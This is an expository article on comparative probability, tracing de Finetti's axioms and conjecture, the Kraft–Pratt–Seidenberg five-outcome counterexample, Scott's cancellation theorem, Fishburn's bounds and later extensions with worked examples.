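# The Kraft–Pratt–Seidenberg counterexample to representing comparative probability

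## De Finetti's axioms and his conjecture

Comparative probability studies judgements of likelihood made without numbers, for example that rain tomorrow is more likely than snow, or that a home win is at least as likely as a draw. Its central question is when some assignment of probabilities agrees with a system of such judgements, so that the event judged more likely always has the higher probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), who regarded probability as simply a person's degree of confidence, gave the subject its standard axioms. He later conjectured that, on any finite set of possibilities, judgements that satisfy these axioms always agree with some assignment of probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an ordering of the events formed from five possibilities.

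### Ranking events

In *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek uses the example of a game show with three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. An outcome is one of finitely many mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which happens. Here the outcomes are a, b and c, named after the door that hides the car. An event is a set of outcomes, and it is true if one of them happens, so "ac" is short for "a or c". Three outcomes make eight events: the impossible event ∅, the single doors a, b and c, the pairs ab, ac and bc, and the certain event abc, also written Ω. With n outcomes there are 2ⁿ events.

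A comparative ordering ranks events by likelihood. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as likely as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, then X is strictly more likely, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the two events tie.

De Finetti's axioms, in the form that Konek gives, are these, for all events X, Y and Z:

1. Non-triviality: Ω ≻ ∅. The certain event is strictly more likely than the impossible one.
2. Non-negativity: X ≽ ∅. Nothing is less likely than the impossible event.
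3. Transitivity: X ≽ Z whenever both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z.
4. Totality: at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds. Any two events compare, if only as a tie.
5. Additivity: if Z has no outcome in common with X or with Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z. Adding the same disjoint event to both sides never changes a comparison.

Konek and others call the fifth axiom quasi-additivity, because it concerns an ordering and not sums of numbers. Suppose a contestant thinks door a is more likely than b, b is more likely than c, and c is at least possible, so that a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ ∅. Since a ≻ b, she must also hold ac ≻ bc, because c is added to both sides. In the same way, b ≻ c yields ab ≻ ac, and c ≻ ∅ yields both abc ≻ ab and bc ≻ b. Continuing in this way shows that her three initial judgements settle every comparison except the one between a and bc. She can still judge a more likely than bc, less likely,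 or equally likely.

Konek's own contestant ranks the single doors a ≻ b ≻ c but has no view on how ac compares with bc, so she violates both totality and additivity.

### Probabilities that agree with an ordering

A probability function p assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and these numbers sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of its outcomes' numbers. An ordering is representable if some probability function agrees with it, meaning that X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y) for all events X and Y.

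All three ways of completing the contestant's ranking are representable. If she holds a ≻ bc, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a, b and c agree with her ranking. If she ranks a level with bc, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 work, and if she holds bc ≻ a, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 work. Many other numbers would work in the first and third cases, since a ranking of so few events only loosely constrains the probabilities.

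A probability p can also fit an ordering in a weaker sense. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, says that p almost agrees with an ordering if X ≽ Y always implies p(X) ≥ p(Y), whether or not the converse holds. Such a p never reverses a strict comparison but may turn it into a tie. For example, a probability of 1/3 for each door almost agrees with the contestant who holds bc ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. It makes the single doors equally likely, and likewise the pairs, but it never ranks an event she considers less likely above one she considers more likely. Conder and Slinko (2003), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture*, construct orderings with which some p almost agrees but no p agrees.

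Every representable ordering obeys the five axioms. Let p be a probability measure that agrees with ≽. Non-triviality holds because p(Ω) = 1 and p(∅) = 0, and non-negativity holds because p(X) ≥ 0 for every event X. Transitivity and totality hold because ≥ is transitive and total on the real numbers. For additivity, let Z be disjoint from X and from Y. Then p(X ∪ Z) = p(X) + p(Z) and p(Y ∪ Z) = p(Y) + p(Z), so p(X ∪ Z) ≥ p(Y ∪ Z) if and only if p(X) ≥ p(Y).

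This proof depends on replacing one of de Finetti's original postulates with non-negativity. De Finetti (1931), in *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, the Spanish translation of his Italian paper, gives four postulates: totality, transitivity, additivity, and a requirement that every possible event rank strictly above the impossible event and strictly below the certain one. A probability function can assign zero to a possible event, and the ordering it generates then violates the last postulate. With non-negativity in its place, every representable ordering satisfies the axioms.

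This leaves open the converse, whether every ordering that obeys the axioms is representable. Small cases suggest so. Conder and Slinko, who also count every possible event as likelier than the impossible one, note that with fewer than five outcomes every ordering without ties is representable. The axioms are also stronger than they look, as De Finetti illustrates with the Italian football championship. Someone who thinks Roma likelier to win the title than Ambrosiana, and Lazio likelier than Milan, must think a Roman winner likelier than a Milanese one. With initials for the clubs, RL ≻ AL because R ≻ A, and AL ≻ AM because L ≻ M.

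The general rule is that if X ≽ X′ and Y ≽ Y′, where X and Y are disjoint and X′ and Y′ are disjoint, then X ∪ Y ≽ X′ ∪ Y′. De Finetti's proof of it, in a footnote, takes for granted that certain leftover pieces of the events never overlap. They can, but the rule is sound:

- Add the part of Y outside X′ to both sides of X ≽ X′. The right-hand side becomes X′ ∪ Y.
- Add the part of X′ outside Y to both sides of Y ≽ Y′. The left-hand side becomes X′ ∪ Y.
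- Join the two comparisons by transitivity, then add the overlap of X′ and Y to both ends. The result is X ∪ Y ≽ X′ ∪ Y′.

Comparisons of events add up much as inequalities between numbers do, but the axioms alone let us add two comparisons only when the events on each side are disjoint. We can add the numerical inequalities p(X) ≥ p(X′) and p(Y) ≥ p(Y′) whether or not the events overlap. It is not obvious whether anything is lost by requiring disjoint events.

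### Why comparisons came first

In the first half of the 1931 paper, De Finetti had already defined numerical probabilities through betting. A person states a price for a ticket that pays one lira if an event happens, and must then buy or sell as many tickets at that price as anyone wants. That price is the person's probability for the event. The person is coherent if no combination of bets guarantees a loss, and coherence requires the probability that one of two incompatible events happens to equal the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti imagines a contest with two Italian competitors, and a bookmaker who gives them chances of 0.60 and 0.20 but puts an Italian victory at 0.75. An opponent buys a ticket from the bookmaker for 75 lire that pays 100 if an Italian wins, and sells the bookmaker 100-lira tickets on the two competitors for 60 and 20. The payouts cancel whoever wins, and the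 opponent keeps 5 lire.

De Finetti expected readers to distrust this approach, because a person's attitude to a bet might reflect a taste for risk or a fear of it rather than confidence in the event. He also conceded that the set-up could look artificial.

Another of his reasons was that the law that probabilities of disjoint events add is partly a convention. Someone could report the square of every probability and the ranking of events would stay the same, but disjoint events with values u and v would then combine to (√u + √v)² instead of u + v. De Finetti argued that under every such change of scale, the likelihood of a union of disjoint events still depends only on the likelihoods of its parts and rises with them. The additivity axiom expresses this without a scale. He compared this approach to doing geometry without coordinates.

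De Finetti could then define coherence a second time, without using prices, by calling a person coherent if their comparisons do not contradict the four postulates. He argued for additivity from what people would sacrifice. Suppose you would make certain sacrifices to secure a benefit if A happens, and further sacrifices to extend the benefit to B, where A and B are disjoint. If C is also disjoint from A and you think it at least as likely as B, you would make those further sacrifices to extend the benefit to C instead. So you treat "A or C" as at least as likely as "A or B". He said such arguments were deliberately vague because the psychology they describe is vague too.

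The argument makes additivity plausible, but it does not show that everyone who meets the postulates could put numbers on their opinions. If some people could not, the two definitions of coherence would not be equivalent.

### What he claimed, and when

De Finetti derived numerical probabilities from the postulates in 1931 with the help of extra events. Suppose that n mutually exclusive events are equally likely and that one of them must happen. By the postulates, any m of them together are exactly as likely as any other m, and more likely than any smaller number of them, so m/n can serve as their probability. Any other event E can then be compared with these combinations for larger and larger n. The fractions for combinations less likely than E and the fractions for those more likely than E close in on a single number, which is P(E).

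The method requires that the outcomes can be divided into any number of equally likely classes, which is impossible for a finite set of outcomes. If five outcomes are divided into six classes, for example, at least one class is empty. If all six are equally likely, each is only as likely as the impossible event, and so is the certain event, which contradicts non-triviality. De Finetti simply told the reader to imagine the classes.

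Even with them, he did not claim full agreement. He pointed out that a possible event may get probability zero. Such an event has the same probability as the impossible event, although the ordering ranks it strictly higher. The construction therefore gives only almost agreement, and Regoli goes too far in crediting the 1931 paper with a probability that fully represents the ordering.

In his 1937 Paris lectures, de Finetti says that adding the fourth axiom to the other three suffices "in order to construct rigorously the whole theory of probability" (quoted by Suppes in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*). This sentence is easy to mistake for the conjecture, but the construction he then describes again relies on divisions into equally likely cases.

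This probably explains why accounts of the history differ. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, credit the 1931 paper with the first precise axioms for comparing events, and add that de Finetti considers there whether an agreeing probability exists. That is fair, but he had the help of equally likely classes. He does not ask in that paper what the postulates alone achieve on a finite set.

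He took up that question in 1949, in a reply to his friend the mathematician George Pólya, who thought numbers should have little place in modelling belief. According to Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, the reply deals only with the 2ⁿ events that n outcomes generate, without the auxiliary events. De Finetti treated each comparison as a linear inequality, so ab ≻ c becomes p(a) + p(b) > p(c). An ordering is representable if some probability function satisfies all its inequalities and the equations for its ties. He conjectured that every ordering that obeys his axioms is representable.

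Snow reports that de Finetti knew auxiliary events could rescue the conjecture if it failed, and suggests that part of its appeal was that it did without them. This is speculative but plausible. An unlimited supply of equally likely events brings to mind coins and lottery wheels, an awkward foundation for someone who denied that objective probabilities exist. A reply to Pólya would also be more persuasive if it started with the comparisons a person actually makes and introduced numbers only at the end, to summarize them. Snow is less convincing when he presents betting as a later replacement for this project, since the 1931 paper already contains both.

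The third date, 1951, comes from Konek, who cites a work of that year for the claim that the axioms are sufficient as well as necessary. That work is probably the 1949 conference paper, which was published in 1951. If so, the conjecture dates from 1949, while its axioms and a theorem for a richer setting come from the 1931 paper.

Let Ω be a finite set of outcomes, and let ≽ be an ordering of all its events that satisfies non-triviality, non-negativity, transitivity, totality and additivity. De Finetti conjectured that there is then a probability function p on Ω such that, for all events X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y).

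## The five-outcome ordering that no probability fits

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted de Finetti's conjecture with a ranking of the 32 events formed from five outcomes, a, b, c, d and e. Four of its comparisons together rule out every probability function. If some probability function p agreed with the ranking, each comparison would give an inequality between probabilities. In the right-hand column, a stands for p(a), and so on.

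| Comparison | Inequality |
|---|---|
| d ≻ ac | d > a + c |
| bc ≻ ad | b + c > a + d |
| ae ≻ cd | a + e > c + d |
| acd ≻ be | a + c + d > b + e |

The left-hand sides of the inequalities add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, and so do the right-hand sides. If the inequalities all held, that number would be greater than itself, so no probability function agrees with the ranking.

The first three inequalities together contradict the fourth. Adding the second and third and cancelling a and c gives b + e > 2d. Adding d to both sides of the first gives 2d > a + c + d. So be must be more probable than acd, but the fourth comparison is that acd is more probable than be.

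Numerical inequalities can be added, but the axioms cannot reproduce the step through 2d because no event contains d twice. They allow two comparisons to be combined only when the events on each side are disjoint, and the right-hand events in bc ≻ ad and ae ≻ cd share d.

This rules out only one way of deriving be ≻ acd from the first three comparisons. The axioms might still imply it through other events, in which case the four comparisons would violate the axioms and would not refute the conjecture. Konek correctly concludes that no such derivation exists, but the informal argument given for this is insufficient. It says that transitivity and additivity leave the order of be and acd open because neither event, nor any larger event containing one of them, appears in the first three comparisons. But in de Finetti's football example, R ≻ A and L ≻ M imply RL ≻ AM, although neither RL nor AM,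 nor any larger event containing one of them, appears in those two comparisons. A proof requires a complete ranking of all 32 events that contains the four comparisons and obeys the axioms.

### Building the ranking

*A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) gives a general method for building such rankings. The method starts from numbers that turn the conflicting comparisons into ties, then breaks the ties in the way that causes the conflict.

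The outcomes a, b, c, d and e have weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and the weight of an event is the sum of the weights of its outcomes. Ranking heavier events above lighter ones settles all but nine of the 496 pairs of events, which are tied. Four of the ties are between d and ac (both weigh 6), bc and ad (7), ae and cd (11), and acd and be (12). The other five come from adding the same outcomes to both sides of one of these four. For example, adding b to d and to ac gives bd and abc, which both weigh 8.

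Removing the outcomes that two tied events share leaves one of the four comparisons, which breaks the tie. For instance, bd ≻ abc because removing b from both leaves d and ac, and d ≻ ac.

| Comparison | Ties that it breaks (weight in brackets) |
|---|---|
| d ≻ ac | d ≻ ac (6), bd ≻ abc (8), de ≻ ace (16), bde ≻ abce (18) |
| bc ≻ ad | bc ≻ ad (7), bce ≻ ade (17) |
| ae ≻ cd | ae ≻ cd (11), abe ≻ bcd (13) |
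| acd ≻ be | acd ≻ be (12) |

The result is a ranking without ties. From least to most likely, its lower half is

∅, a, b, ab, c, ac, d, ad, bc, abc, bd, abd, e, cd, ae, be

and its upper half is

acd, bcd, abe, abcd, ce, ace, de, ade, bce, abce, bde, abde, cde, acde, bcde, abcde.

The upper half consists of the complements of the events in the lower half, in reverse order. An event's complement contains exactly the outcomes that the event lacks. The lower half ends with be, so the upper half begins with its complement, acd.

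### Why the ranking obeys the axioms

Non-triviality and non-negativity hold because ∅ comes first in the list and abcde comes last. Every other event lies strictly between them, so the ranking also satisfies the stricter postulate that de Finetti used in 1931.

The ranking is total and transitive because it is a single list in which each event has one place. No three events have the same weight, so each tie-break only decides which of two neighbours comes first. If three events X, Y and Z had been tied, the tie-breaks could have formed a cycle, with X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X, which no single list can satisfy.

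Additivity takes slightly more work. Let X and Y be different events, and let Z be disjoint from both. The order of X and Y depends only on the outcomes they do not share:

- If their weights differ, the shared outcomes contribute equally to both, so the difference comes entirely from the other outcomes.
- If their weights are equal, the rule for breaking ties removes the shared outcomes before it compares anything.

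Adding Z to both events only gives them more outcomes in common. Removing all the common outcomes leaves the same outcomes as before, so X ∪ Z and Y ∪ Z are ordered the same way as X and Y. For example, adding be to d and ac gives bde and abce. Removing b and e gives d and ac again, so bde ≻ abce because d ≻ ac.

The ranking therefore satisfies all five axioms and contains the four comparisons, and de Finetti's conjecture is false.

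### The original construction

According to Stelzer's *Some Results Concerning Subjective Probability Structures with Semiorders* (1967), a Stanford technical report, the 1959 example used a slightly different idea. In the letters used here, the weights are 1 − ε for a, 2 for b, 3 − ε for c, 4 − ε for d and 6 for e, where ε is any number between 0 and 1/3. These weights already make the first three comparisons strict. For instance, d weighs 4 − ε and ac only 4 − 2ε. They also put be, at 8, just above acd, at 8 − 3ε, with no other event between them.

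So far the ranking is representable, because dividing the weights by their total gives a probability function that agrees with it. The last step swaps be and acd and leaves every other event in place. The two are adjacent in the ranking, so their order relative to every other event stays the same and the ranking remains transitive. It also remains additive, because be and acd have no outcome in common and together contain all five. No outcome can be added to both or removed from both, so additivity does not link this comparison to any other.

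Stelzer did the full check with a Fortran program written for Stanford's IBM 7090. The program built the table of comparisons from the weights, made the swap, and tested the axioms one at a time.

Stelzer's ranking differs from the one above because it contains ties, such as the one between ab and c, which both weigh 3 − ε. But the same swap also produces the ranking above. Weights of 0.9, 2, 4.9, 5.9 and 10 for a to e give that ranking, except that be comes just after acd instead of just before it. Exchanging these two neighbours in the middle of the list of 32 turns a representable ordering into one that no probability fits.

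Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, follow the logician Krister Segerberg and give the example's comparisons as ab ≻ c, ac ≻ bd, bc ≻ ae and de ≻ abc. These are the original four comparisons reversed, with the outcomes renamed. The weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 also produce this version if we break every tie the other way.

The four basic ties can be broken in 16 ways, and all 16 resulting orderings satisfy the axioms by the argument already given. Only the original ordering and its mirror image cannot be represented by a probability. For any probabilities, if you subtract the right side of each of the four inequalities from its left side, the four differences sum to zero, so they cannot be all positive or all negative. Small changes to the weights can produce any other mixture of signs without disturbing the rest of the ranking.

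### How close a probability comes

Dividing the weights by their total, 24, gives a probability function with values 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24. This function almost agrees with the ranking. It reverses none of the 496 strict comparisons but turns nine of them into ties.

No other choice of numbers can save the four distinctions that cause the trouble. If p almost agrees with the ranking, none of the four differences is negative. Since they sum to zero, each of them must be exactly zero. Every such p therefore satisfies three equations:

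- d = a + c
- b = 2a
- e = 2c

Because the five probabilities sum to 1, d must have probability 1/4, and the events be and acd must each have probability 1/2. The probability of a can be anything from 0 to 1/20, and its value determines those of b, c and e. The person judges d strictly more likely than ac, yet every probability function that respects the direction of all her other judgements makes the two equal.

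De Finetti's axioms guarantee a probability that almost agrees with the ordering when there are five outcomes, but not when there are six, so he was wrong about more than ties.

### Fewer outcomes, and more

Five is the smallest number of outcomes for which the conjecture fails. With four outcomes, the axioms leave many more comparisons open than in the three-door game show. *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 14 possible rankings without ties when the order of the single outcomes is fixed. All 14 come from probabilities.

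Allowing ties does not change the threshold. Linglib's *Epistemic Comparative Likelihood*, part of a library of proofs for the proof-checking program Lean, contains a theorem that every ordering on fewer than five outcomes is representable, with or without ties, and a companion theorem that some ordering on five outcomes is not. The library treats the hardest case, four outcomes, in *Fourier-Motzkin Elimination, Farkas' Lemma, and Cancellation*. If one of the four outcomes is no likelier than the impossible event, the problem reduces to three outcomes. Otherwise the proof goes through the possible arrangements and gives suitable weights for each.

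Counterexamples also exist for every number of outcomes above five. We can construct one by adding outcomes to the ranking of 32 events and ignoring the new outcomes when comparing events. Each of these is then as likely as the impossible event, the axioms still hold, and the same four comparisons rule out every probability function.

Conder and Slinko used a computer to count the orderings on five and six outcomes. They considered only orderings with no ties, where every possible event is more likely than the impossible one, and they fixed the order of the single outcomes to avoid counting relabellings of the same ordering.

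| Outcomes | Orderings | Some p agrees | Some p almost agrees, none agrees | No p even almost agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 40,055 | 5,202 |

The total of 546 corrects an earlier count of 561 by the mathematician Peter Fishburn. He also showed that every exception on five outcomes contains four comparisons that cancel out, as the four above do. Four such comparisons are the simplest way to break a more general rule that all representable orderings obey.

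About 5 per cent of the orderings on five outcomes are not representable, rising to about 27 per cent on six. These are shares of all mathematically possible orderings, and people's actual judgements may be unrepresentable much more or much less often.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg left open whether every ordering on five outcomes has a probability that almost agrees with it. The zero in the first row of the table shows that every one does. They already knew that this fails for six outcomes, since their paper, as Regoli notes, contains a second counterexample, an ordering on six outcomes with which no probability even almost agrees. Conder and Slinko found 5,202 such orderings on six outcomes, about 3 per cent of the total. A person who held one of them would obey all of de Finetti's axioms, but any probabilities assigned to the outcomes would reverse at least one of her strict judgements.

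## The conditions that do guarantee a probability

In the same 1959 paper that refuted the conjecture, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg strengthened de Finetti's axioms to make them sufficient as well as necessary for a probability representation. Most later authors use the simpler version that the logician Dana Scott published in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964).

### Scott's theorem

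Scott proved that an ordering of the events on a finite set of outcomes is representable if and only if it satisfies four axioms. As Konek states the theorem, the first three are de Finetti's non-triviality, non-negativity and totality, and the fourth is cancellation. Cancellation applies to two lists of events, X₁, …, Xₙ and Y₁, …, Yₙ, when each outcome belongs to as many events in the first list as in the second. If each Xᵢ is at least as likely as Yᵢ, then each Xᵢ must be exactly as likely as Yᵢ.

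The lists can have any length, and an event can appear in them more than once, so the fourth axiom amounts to infinitely many cancellation conditions.

Konek explains cancellation by counting true events. If two lists of events contain each outcome equally often, they also contain equally many true events, whichever outcome occurs. So if each event in the first list is at least as likely as its counterpart in the second, none can be strictly likelier. The four comparisons behind the counterexample break this rule. Their left-hand events are d, bc, ae and acd, and their right-hand events are ac, ad, cd and be.

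| Outcome that happens | True events on the left | True events on the right |
|---|---|---|
| a | ae, acd | ac, ad |
| b | bc | be |
| c | bc, acd | ac, cd |
| d | d, acd | ad, cd |
| e | ae | be |

The two sides contain equally many truths in every row, yet the ranking puts each left-hand event strictly above its partner.

Every representable ordering satisfies cancellation. Adding up the probabilities of the events in a list counts each outcome's probability once for every event that contains it, so two lists that contain each outcome equally often have the same total. If no event in the first list is less probable than its partner in the second, then none can be more probable either.

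Scott's axioms omit transitivity and additivity because cancellation implies them. For additivity, suppose that X ≽ Y and that Z is disjoint from both, but that Y ∪ Z ≻ X ∪ Z. Then the lists X, Y ∪ Z and Y, X ∪ Z contain every outcome equally often, but each event in the first list is at least as likely as the matching event in the second, and one is strictly more likely, which cancellation forbids. The other half of additivity follows in the same way, and transitivity follows from the lists X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X.

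Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's own condition, known as strong additivity, has the same effect. According to Conder and Slinko, it relies implicitly on multisets, collections in which an item can occur more than once. The proof that no probability fits the ranking needed such a collection at the step involving 2d. Few readers understood multisets well at the time, and Scott's wording prevailed.

Scott also generalized the result. He derived it from a lemma about any finite set of vectors with rational coordinates, as Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) explain in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Events are the special case in which every coordinate is 0 or 1. He claimed that the theorem extends to infinite collections of events, but Konek notes that the proof remains unpublished.

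### Why cancellation is enough

The harder half of the theorem is that cancellation guarantees a probability. The proof turns each comparison X ≽ Y into a vector with one entry per outcome. The entry is 1 if the outcome belongs only to X, −1 if it belongs only to Y, and 0 otherwise.

| Comparison | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≻ ac | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| bc ≻ ad | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
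| ae ≻ cd | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| acd ≻ be | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probability function p is also a vector, with the probabilities of the outcomes as its entries. Its product with a comparison, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, is p(X) − p(Y). So p agrees with the ordering if its product with every strict comparison is positive and its product with every tie is zero. Geometrically, p must make an acute angle with every strict comparison.

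To find out when such a direction exists, form two sets of vectors:

- A contains every sum of comparison vectors, each multiplied by any number that is not negative.
- U contains every weighted average of the strict comparison vectors with their signs reversed.

Suppose first that A and U have no point in common, and let w be the vector from U to A along the shortest line between them. Then w has a product of at least zero with everything in A and a negative product with everything in U, so the plane through the origin at right angles to w separates the two sets. This is a case of the separating hyperplane theorem. Because U contains the reversed strict comparisons, w has a positive product with each strict comparison.

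The last step is to turn w into a probability function. Each outcome is at least as likely as ∅, so no entry of w is negative. Since Ω ≻ ∅, the entries have a positive sum, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities. Because the ordering is total, if X ≽ Y fails then Y ≻ X, and so p(Y) > p(X). Therefore X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y).

Now suppose that A and U share a point. Then some combination of comparisons, at least one of them strict, adds up to zero. Since all the entries are whole numbers, the multipliers can be chosen to be fractions. Multiplying by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers, and a comparison with multiplier 3 goes into the lists three times. The resulting pair of lists violates cancellation.

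So either an agreeing probability exists or some whole-number combination of comparisons cancels. A result of this form is called a theorem of the alternative. In the five-outcome ranking, the first three vectors add up to (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1). This sum is in A, and it is also in U because it is the negative of the vector for acd ≻ be.

The vectors can also stand for bets. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, treats d ≻ ac as a willingness to accept a bet that wins 1 if d happens and loses 1 if a or c happens. A person with the five-outcome ranking considers each of the four bets in the table favourable and accepts them all, but their combined payoff is zero whatever happens.

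However, she does not face a certain loss. In Slinko's restatement of another result from the 1959 paper, some probability almost agrees with an ordering exactly when no collection of acceptable bets loses in every outcome. De Finetti's betting test of coherence, applied to these bets, would therefore reject the 5,202 orderings on six outcomes with which no probability even almost agrees, but would reject no ordering on five outcomes.

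### How many conditions matter

For a given number of outcomes, only finitely many cancellation conditions matter. Conder and Slinko consider orderings without ties and sort the conditions by how many different comparisons they involve, counting a repeated comparison once. The conditions with two or three different comparisons follow from de Finetti's axioms.

The vectors help show why. De Finetti's football rule lets us add two comparisons if their left-hand events are disjoint and their right-hand events are disjoint. Once we remove the outcomes that the two sides of each comparison share, this condition means that the sum of the two vectors contains no 2 or −2. If three vectors add up to zero, any two of them add up to the negative of the third, which has no such entry, so the axioms imply the opposite of the third comparison. In the counterexample, which has four comparisons, all six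 pairs produce a 2 or −2. For example, bc ≻ ad and ae ≻ cd add up to (0, 1, 0, −2, 1), so the axioms cannot combine them directly.

The condition for four comparisons is therefore the first to add a requirement, and it is enough to guarantee a probability for five outcomes. Peter Fishburn defined f(n) as the smallest number k such that every ordering without ties on n outcomes is representable if it meets the conditions for four to k comparisons. Thus f(5) = 4. For n ≥ 5, the known bounds are n − 1 ≤ f(n) ≤ n + 1.

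The upper bound comes from the 1959 paper and is easier to prove. If vectors with n entries cancel, then some n + 1 or fewer of them cancel with suitable multipliers. If some p almost agrees with the ordering, n vectors are enough, because the cancelling vectors are at right angles to p and so lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Fishburn proved the lower bound with an elaborate construction and conjectured that f(n) is always n − 1.

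Six outcomes fit the conjecture. Conder and Slinko found that of the 45,257 orderings on six outcomes that are not representable, 44,987 violate the condition for four comparisons and the other 270 violate the condition for five, so f(6) = 5. But the conjecture fails for seven outcomes. Their counterexample gives the outcomes a to g the weights 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, ranks heavier events above lighter ones, and breaks the ties with seven comparisons:

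- bc ≻ ad
- ae ≻ cd
- ac ≻ bfg
- deg ≻ ab
- bdf ≻ acg
- acf ≻ bde
- bdg ≻ cef

All seven cancel, but no six of them do. The ordering meets the conditions for four, five and six comparisons and is still not representable, so f(7) is at least 7. In another of their examples on seven outcomes, the seven comparisons cancel only if one occurs twice, so the lists must have eight items.

Slinko's survey, revised in 2008, contains stronger lower bounds. Conder had shown that f(n) is at least n for every n from 7 to 13, which leaves only n and n + 1 as possible values. It was still unknown then whether f(7) is 7 or 8. Simon Marshall had proved that f(n) is also at least n for many larger primes n, including 1,725 of the 1,842 primes between 132 and 16,000. Conder and Slinko amended their conjecture to f(n) = n for all n ≥ 7.

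Whatever the exact values, f(n) grows without limit. No fixed number of comparisons is enough for finite sets of every size.

### Adding events instead of axioms

Another way to guarantee a probability is to keep de Finetti's axioms and apply them to more events. Ibeling and colleagues trace one version, which they call polarization, to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. It splits outcomes into equally likely halves, as a fair coin toss would.

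Suppose the person with the five-outcome ranking also considers two tosses of a coin. She judges each outcome equally likely to occur together with HH, HT, TH or TT, so each outcome splits into four equally likely pieces. Since d ≻ ac, she must also think "d with HH" likelier than "ac with HH". Otherwise "ac" would be at least as likely as "d" with each of the four results, and joining these comparisons would give ac ≽ d. The same holds for her other comparisons, so she can assign each of the four to a different result:

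- with HH, d ≻ ac
- with HT, bc ≻ ad
- with TH, ae ≻ cd
- with TT, acd ≻ be

These comparisons have no pieces in common, so de Finetti's axioms allow her to join them. The left-hand pieces together must then be more likely than the right-hand pieces together. But each side has two pieces of a, one of b, two of c, two of d and one of e. Pieces of the same outcome are equally likely, so the two sides must be equally likely. Her ranking of the 32 events obeys the axioms, but she cannot extend it to the coin tosses without violating the axioms.

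The argument works for any violation of cancellation, provided there are enough tosses to give each comparison a different result. Conversely, if a probability agrees with an ordering, dividing each outcome's probability equally among the toss results extends the ordering to any number of tosses. So an ordering that obeys de Finetti's axioms is representable exactly when it has such an extension for every number of tosses.

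In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage assumed a richer set of events from the start. His condition is that whenever X ≻ Y, the certain event can be divided into finitely many pieces so unlikely that adding any one of them to Y still leaves it less likely than X. Together with de Finetti's axioms, this guarantees exactly one agreeing probability. No finite set of outcomes meets the condition, because if X is a single possible outcome and Y is the impossible event, the piece that contains X is at least as likely as X in any division.

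The proofs require care even with infinitely many outcomes. In *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, Wakker (1981) found that the published proofs of a closely related theorem worked only if the collection of events was closed under countably infinite unions, and supplied the missing argument for the general case.

In 1976 Suppes and Zanotti, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure*, extended the ordering from events to quantities. Konek's illustration is a travel agent who expects more customers to go to Hawaii than to Acapulco but has no exact estimate for either. An event is a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppes and Zanotti showed that an ordering of events, finite or infinite in number, is representable exactly when it extends to an ordering of all quantities with non-negative whole-number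 values that meets five conditions:

- The ordering is total and transitive.
- The certain event ranks strictly above the impossible one.
- No quantity ranks below the impossible event.
- Adding the same quantity to both sides never changes a comparison.
- If one quantity ranks strictly above another, enough copies of each will outweigh any fixed quantities added to the two sides.

The fourth condition does not require disjointness. The quantity 2d is now available, for instance as the value of a ticket that pays 2 if d happens. The first three comparisons of the counterexample therefore imply be ≻ acd by the same steps as for probabilities. The five-outcome ranking contains the opposite comparison, so it has no such extension.

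De Finetti could object that such additions bring back the auxiliary events his conjecture avoided. Someone with opinions about five outcomes may have none about those outcomes combined with coin tosses, or about tickets that pay 2.

The worry that fair coins involve objective probabilities is less serious. The person only has to judge "d with heads" and "d with tails" equally likely, which is one more comparison, and de Finetti had already used equally likely classes in 1931. The objection also has force only if she must actually hold opinions about the coin. If her ranking only has to be extendable to the coin, the repair requires nothing beyond cancellation, and the coin is just a way of testing for it.

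### Cancellation as an axiom of logic

The infinite family of conditions is awkward for logicians, who want a short list of principles from which every valid statement about comparative likelihood follows. According to *The Logic of Qualitative Probability* (Delgrande, Renne and Sack, 2019), the systems that Krister Segerberg and Peter Gärdenfors built on Scott's theorem in the 1970s need a separate axiom scheme for each length of list. Segerberg called the scheme "formidable". It must spell out every way in which the same number of events on each list can occur, and there are 70 ways for lists of four events and 184,756 for lists of ten.

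Ibeling and colleagues proved that no finite set of axiom schemes can replace the infinite family unless the logic also gains a stronger rule of inference. The k events mentioned in an axiom divide the outcomes into at most 2ᵏ classes, according to which of the events each outcome belongs to. For every m ≥ 6, Fishburn constructed unrepresentable orderings on m outcomes that meet every cancellation condition for up to m − 2 comparisons. If we group the outcomes of such an ordering into m − 3 classes or fewer, the upper bound on f(n) guarantees that the ranking of the events formed from those classes is representable. When m is large enough, every application of the axiom concerns a representable part of the ordering, so the ordering satisfies the axiom even though no probability agrees with the whole ordering.

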